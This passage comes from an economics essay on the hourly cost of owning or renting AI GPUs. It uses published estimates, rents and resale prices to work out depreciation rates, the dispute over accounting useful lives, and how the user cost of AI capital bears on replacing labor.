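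With their other inputs unchanged, that range corresponds to utilization of about 55% to 85%. The estimate without interest, $2.02 at 70% utilization, is barely within the dollar range, and the first-year user cost of $3.48 is above it. A provider with new chips that lose 32% of their value a year could not rely on the result. The cost for a provider with chips in their third year would be just below the range.

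### A lower estimate without interest

Zhuang, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Beyond Benchmarks* that a GPU costs about $0.78 an hour, less than half of Feng and Stiller's $1.70. They priced Nvidia's A800, a version of the A100 made for the Chinese market. They divided its price of 120,000 yuan (about $16,900) by the hours in three years, which gives $0.64 an hour, then added 8 cents for electricity and 6 cents for maintenance. The unrounded total is closer to $0.79, which they use in their comparisons.

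Leaving out interest does not explain why their estimate is so low. Spreading the purchase price over three years without interest gives a yearly charge of 33% of the price, more than the 26% that Feng and Stiller charge over five years with interest. Applied to Feng and Stiller's hardware, which costs about $42,000 per GPU with networking and storage, the three-year method would give about $1.83 an hour.

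The gap comes mainly from the price of the hardware. Zhuang and colleagues chose a cheaper, older chip and counted only the GPU, leaving out the rest of the server, the rack, the network and labor. They also assumed the GPU was busy all the time. Adding 9.33% interest would raise their estimate from $0.79 to about $0.91, and also assuming 70% utilization would raise it to $1.30.

None of this affects their ranking of AI models. They multiplied the same hourly cost by the time each model took to answer 2,993 medical requests, so a higher hourly cost would raise the total for every model by the same percentage. But the hourly cost does affect their comparison between owning and renting, where they compared $0.79 an hour with cloud prices of $2.82 to $5.64 for similar chips.

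For a fair comparison, the owner's cost has to include a complete, connected server and some idle time. If the server and network double the cost of an A800, as they roughly did for the A100 in Cottier and colleagues' estimates, owning it for three years at 9.33% and 70% utilization would cost about $2.50 per busy hour, before labor and the building. That is about half of the $5.08 that Zhuang and colleagues quote for Amazon's cloud, but owning would save little or nothing compared with the cheapest provider.

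## What rents and chip lifespans show about depreciation

Depreciation is the largest part of a GPU's hourly cost and the least certain, because it depends on what the chip will be worth a year from now. Outsiders can look for evidence in rents and used-chip prices, but the two often imply different rates of depreciation.

### Working backward from the rent

If a GPU's rent covers its user cost and its running costs and nothing more, then

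d = (yearly rent − yearly running costs)/q − r.

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) gives rents for one-year H100 contracts, based on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers. The table combines these rents with Feng and Stiller's estimates of $42,000 of capital per GPU, running costs of $0.46 an hour and a required return of 9.33%.

| One-year H100 contract | Rent per hour | Yearly rent after running costs | Share of $42,000 | Depreciation the rent would cover |
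|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $1.70 | $10,900 | 26% | 17% |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | $16,600 | 39% | 30% |

A customer on a one-year contract pays for every hour, so the calculation needs no allowance for idle time. The running costs exclude electricity, and including it would lower each result by about 1.5 percentage points. An owner who expected the chips to lose 32% of their value a year, as Epoch AI assumes, would have needed to charge $2.44 an hour before electricity.

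Strictly, q should be the machine's current value. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a second-hand price of $18,500 for an H100 in March 2026. If adding the server and network roughly doubles that price, as it did for the A100, the machine was worth about $37,000, and the March rent would cover depreciation of 35%.

Rents have risen since. In mid-October 2026, an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A rent of $2.74 would cover depreciation of 38% a year on a $42,000 machine that was never idle, or 27% on one that was idle a fifth of the time.

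The method fails for newer chips. On November 28 the B200, the H100's successor, had an implied rental price of $9.52 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). A year at that rate would bring in $83,000. Cao and colleagues put an eight-GPU B200 system at $600,000, or $75,000 per GPU, so the rent would cover the purchase price in less than a year. Owners are unlikely to expect a B200 to be nearly worthless by next November, so most of that rent must be profit from a shortage.

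Few owners earn such prices on their whole fleet. *How Large is the AI Circle?* compares an October B200 spot price of $8.77 per GPU-hour with the $5.27 SpaceX negotiated for its GPUs and the $2.44 it received.

Another way to estimate depreciation is to follow the rent on one model of chip over several years. If r and d are constant, the rent after running costs falls at the same rate as the chip's value. In the price history published with SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, one-year H100 contracts cost $2.70 to $3.40 in the first half of 2023. By October 2025 the price was $1.70. Measured from the middle of the 2023 range, the rent after running costs had fallen by about 25% a year, close to the 28% yearly loss in Epoch's curve. But by April 2026 the range was back up to $2.10 to $2.70, far above an extrapolation of the earlier trend, and the average fall since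 2023 was only 9% a year.

### What used chips sell for

Cao and colleagues spent a year running a cluster built entirely from second-hand parts, with 128 of Nvidia's V100s, a data center chip from 2017. They also collected resale prices from eBay. The V100 launched at $10,000 and sold for about $60 in March 2026, an average loss of about 44% a year. The 40-gigabyte A100 fell from $12,000 in 2020 to $1,900, an average loss of 27% a year.

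On the curve that Cao and colleagues fitted to the A100's prices, the chip loses 27% of its value over its first four years, 43% of the remaining value in the fifth year and 69% of the rest in the sixth. This pattern of small early losses and large late ones is closer to what a capital recovery factor implies than to a constant rate. But Cao and colleagues had no resale prices for the first three or four years, when the big data centers were still using the chips, so the flat early part of the curve depends on the launch price and the shape of the equation.

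Evidence on newer chips conflicts. Cao and colleagues give a price of $18,500 for a used H100, about 58% of the roughly $32,000 that a new one cost in 2024. But Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines* reported in July 2026 that the H100 had kept nearly 80% of its original value. Barkr's (2026) resale price index, which compares each GPU model with itself over time, even rose 18% from July 2024 to March 2026.

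The analytics firm Silicon Data found that used B200s were selling for 158% of their launch price about a year after they first shipped, according to *新数据显示英伟达B200二手残值达首发价158%，直线折旧在AI加速器市场明显失效* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 金融界. The firm also found that A100s and H100s were worth far more than their book value under three-year or five-year straight-line depreciation. An A100 bought in 2020 would have a book value of zero on either schedule, so any resale price would exceed it.

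These prices come from a thin market. IntuitionLabs' *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (2026) states that its figures are not a record of completed sales and cannot support conclusions about the whole market. SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) reports that the exchange opened this market only in July 2026. Local shortages also distort prices. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that five-year-old A100 servers tripled in price on China's black market after the crackdown, to as much as $82,000.

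Even so, the H100 figures help explain why Epoch AI priced Grok 4 at the same $490 million by rent and by depreciation plus electricity. An H100 that kept 58% to 80% of its value over roughly four years lost only about 6% to 15% a year. A depreciation rate of 32% was therefore too high for those chips, and the low rents that owners charged in 2025 probably did cover their costs, though the owners could not have known that at the time.

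### Why rent can differ from user cost

The formula equates rent with user cost because it assumes investors close any gap by buying or selling machines. That requires competition, a supply of machines that can grow quickly and easy resale, but none of these conditions held well in 2026.

SemiAnalysis found in early 2026 that on-demand GPUs of every type had sold out and that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Rising memory prices had made servers more expensive, so some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters, which worsened the shortage. An owner with machines already running could charge well above user cost until new capacity arrived.

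Some of that high rent may still be user cost. A buyer who pays a shortage price for a server has to charge for the value it will lose when supply catches up. According to MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* (2026), John Arnold, an energy trader on Meta's board, has said that prices for future computing are below today's. If he is right, the market expects rents to fall, and part of the 30% in the table is a forecast. Rents alone aren't enough to separate the expected loss in value from the extra profit.

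The B200 shows how far actual depreciation can differ from forecasts. An owner who bought the chip at its launch price and saw it gain 58% had, in hindsight, a depreciation rate of −58% and a user cost of about −49% of the purchase price. She also earned high rents, which reflected what people expected and how scarce the chips were. The gain in value was a windfall.

Long contracts also weaken the connection, because a company's average rent can reflect the market in the year it signed its contracts more than the current one. In November 2025 a16z's *Charts of the Week* noted that CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, was renewing H100 contracts at only 5% below the original price. SemiAnalysis later heard of renewals at exactly the rates customers had signed two or three years earlier, some for another four years. Even on-demand prices adjust slowly, because providers tend to fix a price and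 let the share of rented machines vary.

Owners also can't easily undo a purchase. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that loan agreements bar CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale from selling their GPU servers in the ordinary course of business. Operators rarely move a rack once they have installed it. In a glut, these owners will accept any rent above the cost of keeping the machine on. On Feng and Stiller's figures, that cost is about $0.53 an hour including electricity, less than a quarter of the first-year cost of owning the machine. Rents could therefore stay far below user cost for years before the old machines left the market, so a cautious buyer will want to expect rents above user cost before committing.

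Part of an installed GPU's value may also come from its site. In December 2025 an A100 rented for $1.35 an hour, which left about $7,800 a year after running costs of $0.46 an hour. Three months later, Cao and colleagues priced a used A100 at $5,800. Anyone with a connected server and spare power could have recovered the chip's price in nine months, but spare power was scarce. Some of the apparent rent on the chip is therefore rent on the power connection and the building.

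### The dispute over accounting lives

Companies publish an accounting useful life, which is their estimate of how long their hardware lasts. *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?* (Brightman, 2026) cites useful lives of five to six years for servers from the filings of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. In 2025 Amazon cut the useful life of some of its AI hardware from six years to five because technology was changing faster. According to Cape Fear Advisors, CoreWeave's lenders agreed to six-year straight-line depreciation with no residual value.

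The investor Michael Burry argues that the chips will be obsolete in two or three years. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) reports his estimate that the largest technology companies will understate their depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Depreciating a $42,000 machine adds $7,000 a year to reported expenses over six years, or $14,000 a year over three. The total is the same, so assuming too long a life raises reported profits now and lowers them later. The assumed life doesn't change the machine's user cost, which depends on the purchase price and the actual loss of value. The dispute matters here because both sides have had to produce evidence on that loss.

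Nvidia has defended the longer lives by pointing to the market for older chips, which can move from training to less demanding work. Mihir Kshirsagar replies in Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* that this market cannot support prices consistent with five or six years of use. There are few buyers for old chips compared with the number of chips Nvidia sells, new generations arrive faster than those buyers can absorb the old ones, and many of the companies able to run used chips are trying to sell their own. A data center with limited power also has a reason to scrap a working chip, because a newer one would earn more from the same electricity.

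His evidence from rents is weaker. He cites December 2025 rents of $2.10 an hour for the H100 and $1.35 for the A100, and concludes that rents had fallen to little more than running costs. But on Feng and Stiller's figures, an H100 rented at $2.10 earns $1.64 an hour after running costs, or 34% of the price of a new machine each year. Rents then rose. His argument about supply could still prove right when the shortage ends.

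Brightman puts the economic life closer to three years. He tests whether a GPU's revenue at 60% utilization covers operating costs, five-year straight-line depreciation and an 8% return on its book value, and finds that it no longer does in the fourth year. His evidence includes H100 rents, which fell below $1 an hour on the open spot market in early 2026. SemiAnalysis was reporting one-year contracts above $2 at the time. With Feng and Stiller's hardware and running costs, a fourth-year H100 would need to earn about $1.57 per available hour to pass his test. It would pass at the March contract rate if it were rented more than 67% of the time, but at $1 an hour it would fail even if it were rented all the time.

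Defenders of longer lives can point to chips that have stayed in service. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, notes that Google Cloud kept Nvidia's P100 until nine years after its launch and that Microsoft's Azure kept the V100 for eight. At one American supercomputing center, operators replaced 0.36% of A100s and 0.82% of H100s a year, which supports Epoch AI's decision to ignore physical decay. CoreWeave has signed A100 contracts that run into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that demand for freely available models will keep older chips useful, because companies can run those models on them.

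However, a chip can stay in service for years and still depreciate quickly. Azure was still renting out V100s in 2024, when Cao and colleagues bought theirs for about $200 each, 2% of the launch price. The current demand for old chips also may not last. MBI Deep Dives points out that rents would be much lower if AI coding tools had not taken off in 2026, and that even the companies selling computing can't know what customers will want in three to five years.

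Rajgopal argues that investors cannot tell from a working chip whether the company has spread the cost correctly or whether the investment paid off, which are the questions they care about. The chip may have earned most of its money early, and the owner also needs a return on the money invested. In the user cost formula, the accounting dispute is about d, and a company can get d right while earning less than r.

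Industry figures indicate that owners of AI hardware may not have been earning a 9.33% return early in 2026. Blockworks cites Azeem Azhar's estimate that AI computing outside China brought in $25 billion in the first quarter, against $21 billion of depreciation. His figures exclude financing costs. If the hardware has an average accounting life of 5.5 years, $21 billion of depreciation a quarter implies an original cost of about $460 billion. Even if companies had already written off half of that, a 9.33% return on the rest would be $5.4 billion a quarter, more than the $4 billion left after depreciation. Rents have risen since then, which will have helped at least the owners who could renegotiate their contracts.

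### Falling AI prices and rising rents

The user cost also affects how far AI will replace labor. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary conference draft, treats AI capital as a combination of computing hardware, software and data. As the user cost of AI capital falls relative to wages, firms use more of it per worker. How much more depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, because the ratio of AI capital to labor is proportional to (wage/user cost)^σ.

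Suppose the user cost halves relative to wages. If σ is 2, firms use four times as much AI capital per worker, and AI's share of income doubles relative to labor's. If σ is 0.5, they use only 1.4 times as much, and AI's relative share falls by 29%. *Our AI work* (2026), a list of the group's papers with short summaries, says that past information technology was not very substitutable for labor as a whole.

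Bontadini and colleagues' equation for the user cost appears to have a sign error. They take the price of AI capital, P, and multiply it by the real required return plus depreciation minus π, where π is the rate at which P falls relative to other prices. But their footnote starts from the standard formula, and working through its steps gives

c = P(ρ + δ + π),

where ρ is the real required return and δ has to mean physical decay only, since π already covers the fall in price. With ρ at 5%, δ at 3% and π at 38.5%, the user cost is 46.5% of the purchase price. Subtracting π gives −30.5%, as if owners paid other people to use their machines. *Our AI work* lists only the conference version, so a correction may still come.

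The sign error affects the level of the user cost more than its trend. If ρ, δ and π are constant, the user cost falls at the same rate as P with either sign. But if prices start to fall faster, the user cost jumps at first under the correct formula. With ρ + δ at 8%, increasing π from 20% to 40% raises the user cost from 28% to 48% of the purchase price, while the draft's formula lowers it.

Most companies buy AI as a service and never see the price of the capital behind it. Bontadini and colleagues therefore use service prices as a proxy for user cost, assuming that competition keeps the two in line. They fitted a trend to the prices of 19 leading AI models released between March 2023 and March 2026. The price per token, the unit of text by which providers charge, fell by 24.5% a year. When they divided each price by the model's score on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, it fell by 38.5%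 a year, with a 95% interval of 14% to 56%.

The adjustment for quality looks too large. The growth rates that the draft gives for Epoch's index imply that scores rose by about a third over the three years. That would turn a 24.5% yearly fall into one of about 31%, close to the 30% that *Our AI work* gives. Dividing by the score is also questionable, because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 100 points to every model's score would not change the ranking or the gaps between models, but it would make the measured fall in price smaller.

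AI can get cheaper while the rent on an old chip rises, because customers pay for useful work and chips are rented by the hour. Better models and software get more work from each GPU-hour. If the rent rises 38%, as it did for the H100 between October and March, but each hour yields twice as much work, the work costs 31% less. When cheaper work attracts enough new customers, demand for GPU-hours grows and pushes rents up further.

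The cost of the finished work is the relevant price for a company choosing between AI and workers, even during a shortage, but it is a poor guide to how fast an H100 depreciates. AI services could get 30% cheaper in a year when the chip gained value, if each hour on it produced enough extra work.
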